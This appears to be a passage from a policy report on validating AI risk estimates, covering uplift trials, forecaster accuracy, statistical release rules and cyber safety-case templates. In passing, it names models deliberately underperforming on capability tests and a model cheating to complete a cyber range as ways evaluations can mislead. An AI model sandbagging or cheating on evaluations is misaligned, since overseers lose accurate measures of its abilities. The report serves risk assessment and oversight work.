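The 14 percent is a bound on wrong judgements only if every wrongly cleared model causes a disaster. Suppose such a model has a 10 percent chance of causing one before its successor replaces it. If all 20 judgements had been wrong, there would be a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) of no disaster. At the usual 95 percent standard, 20 releases without a disaster would therefore not rule out that the developers were wrong every time. The releases are also not 20 independent trials, since the same few companies use similar tests.

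Estimates of annual risk are just as hard to check. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The probability of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7 percent if the lower estimate is right and 98.5 percent if the higher one is. Each year without one therefore lowers the odds favoring the higher estimate over the lower by only about 1.2 percent, and halving those odds would take about 57 such years.

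If a developer withholds a model, there is no outcome to compare with the estimate. Banks have a similar problem, because they don't normally learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid their loans. A bank can find out by lending to a few applicants it would otherwise reject, but a developer can't reasonably release a few models it considers dangerous.

People can observe what happens after a model is released, but the conditions differ from those in the estimate. Testers often switch safeguards off, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards than before. If a year passes without a catastrophic attack, it may be because the model was less capable than OpenAI thought, because the safeguards worked, or because no skilled criminal tried. And if a developer responds to an accurate warning with safeguards that prevent the harm, the outcome won't show that the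 warning was accurate.

Developers also replace their models within months, so an attacker who needs a year may begin with one model and finish with another two generations newer. Murray and colleagues point out that AI capability and attack statistics are changing together. Analysts therefore struggle to attribute a rise in attacks to any particular level of capability.

### Checks on the estimators

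Without outcomes to compare the estimates with, researchers have tested the people and language models that supply them. Murray and colleagues used a language model in place of security experts. In one check, they had it estimate how much various AI systems would help attackers, first from the systems' results on Cybench and then from their results on BountyBench. The two sets of estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

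Murray and colleagues conclude that the estimator is internally consistent, which is the strongest conclusion the result supports. If the language model overestimates how closely hacking puzzles resemble real crime, it will probably do so with both benchmarks, and the estimates will still agree. The researchers acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Their other checks also concern consistency. The estimator's answers reflected differences in difficulty between tasks and moved in sensible directions when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences. But in the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found that it sometimes gave less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although the prompt stated that the imagined AI could solve both. The human experts were not fully consistent either. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline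 without AI. Experts whose guesses are far from the group's should usually give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) held out an AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 simulating the experts, the average error on each of three benchmarks was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the remaining results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

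The ranges were less reliable than the central estimates. Depending on the benchmark, they contained the true value in 39 to 80 percent of cases. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals, but anyone building a risk model has to treat an expert's range as some kind of interval. If they treat it as a 90 percent interval but such ranges contain the true value only 60 percent of the time, the range should be about twice as wide (assuming a normal curve). Letting the simulated experts discuss their answers makes this problem worse. In another test, discussion cut the average difference between experts simulated by the same language model from 2.4 to 0.5 points, while the difference between language models hardly changed.

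On the benchmark CyberGym, the panels also made their largest error when the hidden agent was better than every agent they had seen. A new frontier model is usually in that position, and that is when a release decision would most need the estimates. Much of the accuracy also depended on knowing the agents' names. Without names or a description of the benchmark, the estimates on Cybench and CyberGym correlated negatively with the true scores. (An uninformed panel that guessed near the average of the visible scores would produce this, because hiding a high score lowers that average.) With both names and a description, the correlation rose above 0.9, and the names accounted for most of the gain. The language models were probably drawing on what they already knew about those AI systems, and they would know much less about an unreleased one.

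All of this concerns benchmark scores, which anyone can look up afterwards. The chance that a criminal group succeeds with a model's help can't be checked this way, because it is a rate under stated assumptions and a single attack is compatible with many rates. Lorenz and Fritz could therefore only compare the simulated panels' estimates of such chances with those of human panels. In one earlier study, two panels of human experts estimated the chance that attackers with AI would develop working malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. At least one of those panels must have been wrong by 8.3 points or more on average, but the data do not show which. GPT-5.1's simulated panel came within 5 points of the human panel with the higher estimates.

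Comparisons like this can still uncover mistakes. Both simulated panels estimated lower ransom payments than the human experts had. Their reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the typical payment of $550,000 by 30 percent, the share of victims who pay, when the question was about the payment itself. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median. The correction was justified, but researchers tend to look for mistakes where answers disagree, so a mistake that people and language models share would probably go unnoticed.

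### Forecasts that researchers later scored

Forecasts of how tests and trials will turn out are easier to check because the results are known within months or a few years. Most participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues expected AI to match the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

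A second survey by the institute produced errors in the other direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. The last column divides the second figure by the first:

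| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The trial had so few successes that it can refute only some of these forecasts. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people succeeded. The exact 95 percent interval for that success rate is about 1 to 13 percent, so respondents' forecast of 27 percent was clearly too high. In the control group, 5 of 76 succeeded, and the interval of about 2 to 15 percent includes the forecast of 12 percent. The forecast ratio between the two groups' success rates, 2.3, is also inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial does not show that respondents were wrong about relative uplift.

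Parry and colleagues report that superforecasters were the most accurate group. This is true of the success rates, but the virologists came closer on the ratio. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, and Parry and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions from one noisy result.

Together, the two surveys suggest that experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how well novices using AI would do in a laboratory. Someone who made both errors could still reach a reasonable estimate of risk because the errors partly cancelled, and correcting only one would then make the estimate worse.

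Accuracy on the trial forecast was also only weakly related to a person's view of the later links. The most accurate fifth of respondents put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at a median of 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for everyone. The middle half of all respondents ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. The range of opinion also narrowed considerably, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts and may have converged on a wrong number.

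The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. Respondents to the first put the risk at 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virologists. AI had done that before the second survey, but respondents to that survey initially put the risk of a slightly broader kind of disaster at 0.3 percent. The panels were different, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But a developer who based a threshold on the first survey would have used an estimate five times higher than one who waited for the second.

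Forecasts of hacking ability have also been too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. AISI counts these jumps among the largest since it began testing. Because AISI had fitted its trend to earlier models, this was a fair test of prediction, but it covers only the first step in the chain.

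### From computer tasks to the laboratory

Active Site's trial also tests whether benchmarks predict uplift, because Hong and colleagues chose the AI models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks. Suppose a developer had predicted the trial's result from the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, in which models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16. The control group's success rate was 6.6 percent, or odds of 0.071. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.294, or a success rate of 23 percent. The developer would therefore have expected 17 or 18 of the 77 people with models to succeed, but only four did. Even using 2.63, the lower end of Zhang and colleagues' interval, the developer would have expected 12.

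This is good evidence against applying an uplift figure from computer-based tasks directly to laboratory work, but it does not show why the results differed. The two studies shared several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but differed more in their participants and tasks. Zhang and colleagues graded answers and computer work, while Hong and colleagues measured cells, DNA and virus particles. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

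The gap also varied by laboratory task. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group managed it. Molecular cloning depends more on reasoning about DNA sequences, and one of the benchmarks used to choose the models covered it, but people with models requested the right materials no more often than the control group did. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than the control group, so a developer who had predicted faster work would have looked more accurate than one who had predicted more completed projects.

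In a better-controlled test, researchers would randomly assign people to work with or without the same models, and each person would write a plan for a laboratory task and then carry it out. If the models improved the plans but not the laboratory results, differences between participants or models could not explain the gap.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose doing something similar for many pairs of tasks. Researchers would measure uplift on a safe stand-in and on a target task, then check how well the first predicts the second. The appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6 percent of the variation (0.25²) and narrow the range around a prediction by only 3 percent. The main text gives a stricter example, in which the stand-in explains at least 25 percent of the variation, but even that would narrow the range by only 13 percent. The study would also have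 to exclude the most dangerous target tasks, because researchers can't ethically ask participants to make a weapon.

### Too few trials for a regression

A regression from benchmark scores to uplift needs many pairs of models and trials. The list of public trials published by Vaccaro and colleagues in January 2026 contains nine uplift ratios across four kinds of task. No trial on the list gives ratios for more than three models. The studies by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues would add two ratios, each for a mixture of models.

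With three models and one benchmark, fitting a regression line uses up two of the three data points. To get a 95 percent interval, the analyst must multiply the standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96. With two benchmarks, the regression fits any three results perfectly, even if neither benchmark is related to biology. Pooling all nine ratios doesn't help much, because five benchmarks of random numbers would on average explain 63 percent of the variation among nine results. Real benchmark scores also tend to rise together as models improve, so the analyst could not tell from the regression which benchmarks mattered.

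The ratios are noisy. On plans for acquiring a biological weapon, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in another. That 1.4-fold difference is almost as large as the one between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 within a single trial. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten observations per predictor, so a regression with five benchmarks would need about 50 trials. Developers could learn more from a few trials if they agreed on one task, one kind of participant and one control condition, and repeated that trial with each new model.

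### Tests of single links

Such a series would let developers predict each new trial from the earlier ones. This is harder than what Lorenz and Fritz did, which was to predict a model chosen at random, because a random model usually falls somewhere among the others and a new one often does not. For example, Anthropic's uplift ratios on a virus-reconstruction task rose from 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. A trend line would have predicted more help from Opus 4.6, but that model appeared to help biologists less than Opus 4.5 had. One miss proves little, but if developers published a prediction before every trial, they would build a record of how accurate their predictions are.

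Sealed tasks protect the first link. Testers write them and keep them secret from before a model's training ends, so the answers cannot be in its training data and analysts cannot adjust their estimates to fit. Lorenz and Fritz had to check for memorisation because an early version of Cybench was public before their language models' training data ended. Sealed cyber ranges would be especially useful because testers could predict a model's success rate on an unseen network from its results on older ones, and so measure how much success varies between networks. But sealed tasks become harder to keep secret the more they are used, and they can't show how much a person would gain from the model.

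Researchers can test a risk model by registering its predictions before a study measures the outcome. Murray and colleagues hope to publish the effects that their risk models imply before cyber uplift studies are run, and they expect these studies to provide the least noisy outcomes available. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to keep a secure register, because some of the methods would be dangerous to publish.

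A register needs many entries before it can show whether stated ranges contain the result as often as they should. If an analyst registers ten 90 percent ranges, about nine should contain the result. But an analyst whose ranges are right only 70 percent of the time would still have a 15 percent chance of getting nine or ten right. The trials also have to be large enough to distinguish between predictions. Respondents to the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI models would succeed if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. If five of 77 people succeeded, the interval would be 2 to 14.5 percent, which is compatible with both predictions.

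Data on real attacks are probably the best source for checking the link from uplift to harm. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends that security teams and AI developers build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. Such data could test a prediction by Murray and colleagues. One of their models implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will launch many more double-extortion attacks, in which criminals both lock and steal a victim's data. They expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice.

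Incident data are better at exposing very large errors than at confirming moderate estimates. If a risk model predicted ten times the damage and annual losses barely changed, Murray and colleagues would count that as strong evidence against the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime losses. This is harder to check because it is only about 14 percent of their figure for all cybercrime, and better reporting or a change in defences could produce or hide a shift of that size. Recording the dates when each capability becomes available in closed models and in open-weight models would help analysts separate these causes from the effect of access. For biological weapons, the absence of recent attacks gives only an upper bound on the risk.

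### Do validated links make a validated chain?

Good evidence for each step between benchmark scores and real harm would not establish that the scores predict harm. Suppose benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.7 with uplift in trials, and uplift has a correlation of 0.7 with harm. Both correlations would be strong, but the correlation between scores and harm could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, because the part of uplift that benchmarks predict may not be the part that leads to harm. For example, benchmarks might predict how well people write plans, while harm depends on how well they do the lab work.

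Errors in the links multiply, and testing each link separately does not show whether they occur together. Researchers would also have tested the links on different people and models. A trial with students and last year's models is weak evidence of how much a criminal group would gain from next year's.

In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post, one commenter guesses that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than building an estimate up from benchmarks, especially when the experts know more about the model than its scores. The commenter doubts that benchmark scores are much evidence of the potential impact of Mythos Preview. A direct estimate avoids errors in connecting one link to the next, but nobody can score it when the outcome is a rare catastrophe, whereas parts of a chain can be tested. If the link from benchmarks to uplift fails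 a test, as it did between Zhang and colleagues' tasks and Active Site's laboratory, a developer knows not to rely on any estimate of harm that depends on it.

Where harm is common, developers can test the whole inference from test scores to real-world harm. Phishing by amateurs happens often enough to count, so a developer could use a new model's test scores to forecast the change in phishing losses over the following year, register the forecast, and compare it with what happened. A series of accurate forecasts would be the first direct evidence that the whole method works. That evidence would apply to frequent attacks with modest damage, and a developer would still have to assume that the same reasoning holds for attacks that have never happened.

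## What decision rule should apply when the result is uncertain?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can check the developer's estimate of harm. Two developers with the same test result can reach opposite decisions without either making a statistical mistake. They may disagree about which error is worse, or about whether the test has to show that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

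### One result, opposite decisions

Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 2 of 20 independent runs. The developer's policy is to hold the model back, or add safeguards, if its true success rate is above 20 percent. Under the simplest rule, the developer compares the observed rate with the threshold and releases the model because 10 percent is below 20.

A developer that requires proof of danger would also release the model after two successes in 20 runs. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20 percent would succeed at least twice 93 percent of the time, so two successes are no evidence of a higher rate. Under this rule, the developer would hold the model back only if it succeeded at least eight times.

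A developer that requires proof of safety would hold the model back, because after 2 successes in 20 runs the exact 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is 28 percent, which is above the threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose this reversed test, in which the model counts as dangerous until the data rule that out. The model would pass only if it had no successes in the 20 runs. For any result from one to seven successes, the decision depends only on whether the developer requires proof of safety or proof of danger.

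A Bayesian analysis gives a probability rather than a decision. If every success rate seemed equally plausible before the test, the updated distribution is Beta(3, 19), and the probability that the true rate is above 20 percent is about 18 percent. Whether 18 percent is too high depends on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be.

### The cost-ratio rule

Kaur derives a rule from those costs. Releasing the model does damage if it is dangerous, and holding it back wastes time if it is safe. The expected cost of releasing is no higher than that of holding when

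P(dangerous) × cost of a wrong release ≤ P(safe) × cost of a needless delay

Let *L* be the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a needless delay. Rearranging gives

P(dangerous) / P(safe) ≤ 1 / *L*

The developer should release the model only if the odds of danger are at most the harm of a needless delay divided by the harm of a wrong release. In the example, the odds are 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22. Release is therefore right only if a wrong release would do at most about 4.6 times (0.82 / 0.18) as much harm as a needless delay.

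The cost-ratio cutoff of 4.6 depends on the prior. Treating every rate as equally plausible means starting with an 80 percent probability that the rate is above 20 percent, which is pessimistic for most models. Someone who started with even odds, with the probability spread evenly on each side of the threshold, would put the chance of danger at about 5 percent after the same result and release at any cost ratio below 18. The rule also treats all dangerous models as equally harmful. Under the original prior, if the true rate is above 20 percent, it is about 25 percent on average, so most of the risk comes from models only slightly above the threshold.

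The next table shows how often different rules lead to each mistake when the test has 20 runs. The cost-ratio rule uses the original prior.

| Rule | Successes that allow release | Chance of releasing a model with a true rate of 30% | Chance of holding a model with a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold only on proof of danger | 0 to 7 | 77% | under 0.1% |
| Release if the observed rate is below 20% | 0 to 3 | 11% | 2% |
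| Release if the odds are at most 1/10 | 0 or 1 | 0.8% | 26% |
| Release only on proof of safety | 0 | 0.1% | 64% |

A developer that requires proof of danger from a test this small will release most models that are well over the threshold. Requiring proof of safety nearly eliminates that mistake, but the developer then holds back most models that are well under the threshold.

For rare harms, the cost ratio determines how much evidence a clean result must provide. Kaur considers a regulator who begins with even odds and thinks a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, which is a cost ratio of 100. A test with no harmful responses must then cut the odds a hundredfold. By the figures given earlier, that takes 915 trials if the dangerous harm rate is 1 percent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent. Raising the cost ratio to 1,000 adds only about 457 trials at the 1 percent rate, whereas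 a tenfold lower harm rate requires ten times as many trials. People whose cost ratios differ by a factor of ten may therefore still roughly agree on how large a test should be, if they agree on the harm rate.

Nobody has a good way to measure the cost ratio. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a mathematical model of how long developers should give defenders early access, could not base the cost of delay on public data, so it reports results for a range of costs. Other industries offer little guidance on the cost of disaster. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Developers can avoid false precision by publishing the break-even ratio, 4.6 in the example, and explaining why they believe the real ratio is higher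 or lower.

### Two published rules

Amazon's rule for human uplift trials requires something close to proof of danger, because Gupta and colleagues count an improvement only if it is significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10 percent of the measure's range. The results of a smaller study are less likely to meet this standard when a model is dangerous. Suppose a model improves plans by 15 points on a 100-point scale, scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the study uses 20 measures. With 45 plans written with the model and 90 without it, close to the size of Amazon's comparisons, the improvement would be significant about 60 percent of the time. With 15 and 30 plans, it would be significant only 13 percent of the time, although the model is equally dangerous. The 10-point minimum makes no difference in either study, because an improvement must be about 14 points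 to be significant in the larger one and about 24 in the smaller.

A developer could remove the advantage of small studies by reversing the burden of proof, so that it has to show that the uplift is below 10 points. In the larger study, the 95 percent upper limit is about 7.5 points above the observed rise, so the developer could clear a measure if the observed rise was below 2.5 points. In the smaller study, the limit is 13 points above, so even an observed rise of zero would not be enough.

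Regulators already use this approach elsewhere. For field studies of pesticides, *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* starts by assuming that the product is harmful, because simpler tests have not excluded the risk. Many uplift trials likewise begin after automated tests have failed to rule out danger. The reversed test needs a stated limit, such as Amazon's 10 percent, because no amount of data can establish an effect of exactly zero, as *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains.

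The alarm that Anterola and colleagues propose for the cyber range The Last Ones is far more sensitive. One completion is enough to trigger it, so the lower bound in the rule gives no protection against a stray success. They still have good reasons for a yes-or-no trigger. No model had completed the range before 2026, so the first completion marks a real change, and a cut-off such as 5 percent would be harder to defend. Also, a model that cannot finish the range will never finish it by luck, so a false alarm has to come from something like a fault in the range or a model that cheated. Testers can guard against both by examining the record of the successful run.

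Requiring a second completion would be a cruder safeguard. If faults let a model complete the task in 1 percent of runs, a 10-run test would give a false alarm 9.6 percent of the time under the current rule and 0.4 percent of the time if two completions were required. But the stricter rule would fail to flag a model with a true success rate of 10 percent in 74 percent of tests, compared with 35 percent under the current rule.

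This rule shares a weakness with Amazon's. Anterola and colleagues require developers to fix the number of runs in advance but do not set a minimum. A model with a 10 percent success rate would fail to trigger the alarm 59 percent of the time in a 5-run test and 12 percent of the time in a 20-run test. Any rule that requires action from the developer only after a positive finding should set a minimum test size.

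### Safety margins and early warnings

A safety margin is a gap between the level at which a developer acts and the level it considers dangerous. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, requires one whenever a developer judges whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements in capability after testing, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and people getting around safeguards. The code leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

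One way to set the success rate at which a developer should act is to use the earlier method of multiplying a model's odds of success. Suppose the danger level is a 20 percent success rate, or odds of 0.25, and the developer thinks better tools could double the odds after release. It should then act at odds of 0.125, a success rate of about 11 percent. If better tools could multiply the odds by eight, as a larger computing budget did in AISI's example, it should act at about 3 percent.

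The margin also increases the number of runs needed to show that a model is safe. Ruling out a 20 percent rate with 95 percent confidence takes 14 runs without a success, ruling out 11 percent takes 26, and ruling out 3 percent takes 98. In the 2-in-20 example, the observed rate of 10 percent is just below an 11 percent limit, but the upper bound of 28 percent is far above it. The developer needs both the upper bound and the margin, because the bound covers only sampling error and the margin covers systematic error and later change.

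Early-warning thresholds provide a margin of time before a model reaches a dangerous level. In its 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The tests were meant to show whether a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round. The current version keeps this idea in its "alert thresholds", and Google may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up.

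How far the alert should be below the danger level depends on the rate of progress and the time between tests. Suppose the danger level is a time horizon of 16 hours and horizons double every 4.7 months, AISI's February 2026 estimate for hacking. A developer that tests every three months should set its alert at 16 / 2^(3/4.7), or about 10 hours. If it tests every six months, the alert should be at 6.6 hours. If horizons began to double every three months, a developer testing every three months would need an alert at 8 hours. These figures assume that each test measures the horizon exactly, so a real alert should be lower.

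An alert threshold is useful only if testers can measure performance near it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends tests both at the critical level and within a margin of it. It also recommends setting the threshold when the evaluation is designed, to prevent arguments about it after the results are known.

### When another test is worth the delay

A developer that is unsure can often run more tests before deciding. A test's value is how much it lowers the expected loss from the decision, so a test that could not change the decision has no value.

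In the 2-in-20 example, suppose a wrong release costs 10 times as much as a needless delay. Counting the cost of a needless delay as 1, releasing now has an expected cost of 0.18 × 10, or about 1.8, and holding has an expected cost of 0.82. The developer should hold. If it first ran the test another 20 times, it would release the model after two or fewer new successes, which would happen about 52 percent of the time. The expected cost would fall to 0.51, so the extra runs are worth up to 0.31, or 31 percent of the cost of a needless delay. The same calculation for other cost ratios gives:

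| Cost of a wrong release, relative to a needless delay | Best decision now | Value of 20 more runs, relative to a needless delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Release | 13% |
| 4.6 times | Either | 45% |
| 10 times | Hold | 31% |
| 100 times | Hold | 4% |

More runs are most useful when the decision is close. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the developer would release only if the model failed all 20 new runs, so it should plan either a larger test or no further test. If the model kept succeeding 10 percent of the time, 10 successes in 100 runs would lower the probability of danger to 0.5 percent, which is low enough to release even by that standard.

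Automated tests are nearly always worth running in a close case. If a needless delay would cost $10 million and the cost ratio is 10, another 20 runs are worth up to $3.1 million. At the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, those 20 runs would cost about $3,400, and the developer could run them in parallel within a few days. An eight-week laboratory trial is harder to justify because it would take almost a third as long as a six-month delay. A trial as informative as the 20 runs would barely be worth the wait.

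These values apply when the uncertainty comes from too few runs. If the developer mainly doubts its elicitation, it would learn more from a few runs with better tools or a larger budget.

The developer can also release the model with restrictions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes deployment decisions as covering whether, how and under what conditions to release a model. Suppose limiting access to vetted users would cut the cost of a wrong release by 90 percent but lose 30 percent of the model's benefits. At a cost ratio of 10, the expected cost of limited release would be 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.3, or about 0.43. That is lower than the expected cost of holding the model (0.82) or waiting for 20 more runs (0.51), and the developer could continue testing in the meantime.

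### Precaution and its costs

The case for precaution is strongest when a mistake is severe and permanent. A developer can lift a needless delay, but it cannot recall published weights or undo an epidemic. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin for more consequential and irreversible harms, and some regulators go further. The Dutch nuclear industry accepts a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people but only 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000, so an accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 10,000 times less likely. In the cost-ratio rule, *L* would then grow faster than the number of deaths.

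Developers' incentives are another reason to require proof of safety. A developer bears most of the cost of delaying a release, while other people bear most of the harm from a mistaken release. *The Oracle's Gambit* finds that a developer weighing its private cost of delay may give defenders a shorter period of early access than would be best for society. The developer also controls the tests, and having to prove safety gives it a reason to make them large enough to be informative.

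Precaution also deprives people of the model's benefits, including help with defending their computers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this trade-off for open-weight releases. It compares a yearly loss from delay with the harm that builds up before and after release, and it includes early access for selected defenders. The chance that they have finished deploying the model after a time *τ* is 1 − e^(−*μτ*), where *μ* is the rate of deployment. If deployment takes three months on average, a three-month delay gives a 63 percent chance, six months gives 86 percent and a year gives 98 percent. Extending the delay from six months to a year therefore adds little protection but doubles the loss from delay. Withholding a model also prevents less harm if attackers can soon get an equally capable one elsewhere.

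A strict rule can also raise an alarm for nearly every model. Suppose a developer requires proof of safety in four domains, with 20 runs and a 20 percent threshold in each. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent in every domain would pass all four tests less than 2 percent of the time. If nearly every model fails, the result no longer helps the developer tell safe models from dangerous ones, and its staff will learn to ignore it. With 50 runs per domain, the developer could allow up to five successes in each test and keep the same standard of proof. The model would then pass all four tests 86 percent of the time. In a case like this, the original tests are too small, and lowering the standard of proof would be the wrong remedy.

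Larger tests do not help when a model really exceeds the alert threshold but experts still consider it far from dangerous. Google's framework allows the company to raise the threshold in that situation if it judges the risk acceptable. This keeps the alert from staying on permanently, but it also lets a developer change the threshold after seeing that its model has exceeded it. An outside reviewer could check that the reasons for the change would have applied before the test.

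Many industries compromise by forbidding risks above an upper limit and requiring that risks below it be "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing them until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find this principle vague and blame it for excessive caution and for holding back innovation. But it does make the developer compare the cost of each additional safeguard with its benefit, which a simple choice between release and hold does not.

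### Risk estimates and capability thresholds

The cost-ratio rule requires a probability of danger. A developer could go further and base each release decision on its estimate of expected harm, but Koessler and colleagues advise against this until the estimates are more reliable. They recommend that a developer first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for release decisions. Risk estimates should be one input to setting the thresholds and to the release decision, but not the deciding one.

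Koessler and colleagues see advantages in setting a limit on acceptable risk. Such a limit directly addresses harm to society, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. It also lets a company be equally strict about hacking and biology, and prevents it from deciding after the test that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the limit gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates, and the uncertainty leaves plenty of room to do so. To address this, Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or having different people estimate different steps of an attack so that none of them controls the total.

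A risk estimate can influence a release decision without settling it. Koessler and colleagues propose that a high estimate could oblige the company to run further evaluations or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. In the 2-in-20 example, an 18 percent probability of danger might require one of these steps even if the company's rule allowed release. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences*, a study of tests for genetically modified crops, similarly argues that statistical results should provide context for decisions about food safety but never determine them automatically.

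Their case depends on capability tests being much less uncertain than risk estimates, which they still are, even though elicitation can change a test score several-fold. But a threshold derived from a risk estimate is as uncertain as the estimate. Suppose a company will accept $100 million of added harm a year. It expects 1,000 attempts a year at $1 million of damage per success, and attackers succeed 10 percent of the time without the model. If the test's success rate matches what attackers would achieve with the model, the threshold is 20 percent, because 1,000 × (0.20 − 0.10) × $1 million is $100 million. With 300 attempts a year the threshold would be 43 percent, and with 3,000 it would be 13 percent.

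A model that succeeds in 2 of 20 runs, with an upper bound of 28 percent, passes a proof-of-safety test at the 43 percent threshold and fails at the other two. If the company sets the threshold in advance, it has to choose a number of attackers before it knows whether its next model will pass, when it has less reason to prefer a convenient number. Setting the threshold early does not make the number of attackers easier to estimate.

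## Can confidence in a whole safety case be given as a number?

The cost-ratio rule requires a probability that a model is dangerous, and in the 2-in-20 example that probability came from one test. A developer that relies on the test also assumes that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the testers brought out the model's full ability, and that nobody has overlooked another route to harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It should make these assumptions explicit. Operators of railways and oil rigs have written safety cases for decades. If a developer could assign a probability to every claim in the argument, it could in principle calculate its confidence in the conclusion.

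### A case that a model cannot help hackers

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could make an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks the skill to add unacceptable cyber risk even without safeguards. Developers can no longer make this argument about hacking for the strongest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, but researchers have used the template to test whether anyone can measure confidence in a safety case.

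The template breaks the main claim into smaller ones until a test result can support them directly:

1. Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model would not help anyone carry out known kinds of attack, and it poses no risk of new kinds.
3. For known attacks, the model fails even in the easiest scenarios that would cause concern. In one of these, it would let a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
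4. The model scores below the apprentice's level on two sets of hacking puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
5. The puzzles and the pass marks are a good guide to real attacks.
6. The low scores do not come from weak elicitation or from a model that deliberately underperformed.

Most steps also need a side-claim, which is a condition that must hold for the smaller claims to establish the larger one. For example, the list of scenarios has to include the easiest ones. Some side-claims have no supporting evidence. Goemans and colleagues, for instance, assume that weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important ways to underestimate a model.

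The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues treats every claim as either true or false, though they suggest that later work could assign probabilities to claims and propagate them through the argument. The template lists eight defeaters, or reasons the argument could fail, including the possibility that evaluators under commercial pressure choose tasks the model does badly on.

### Logic and defeaters

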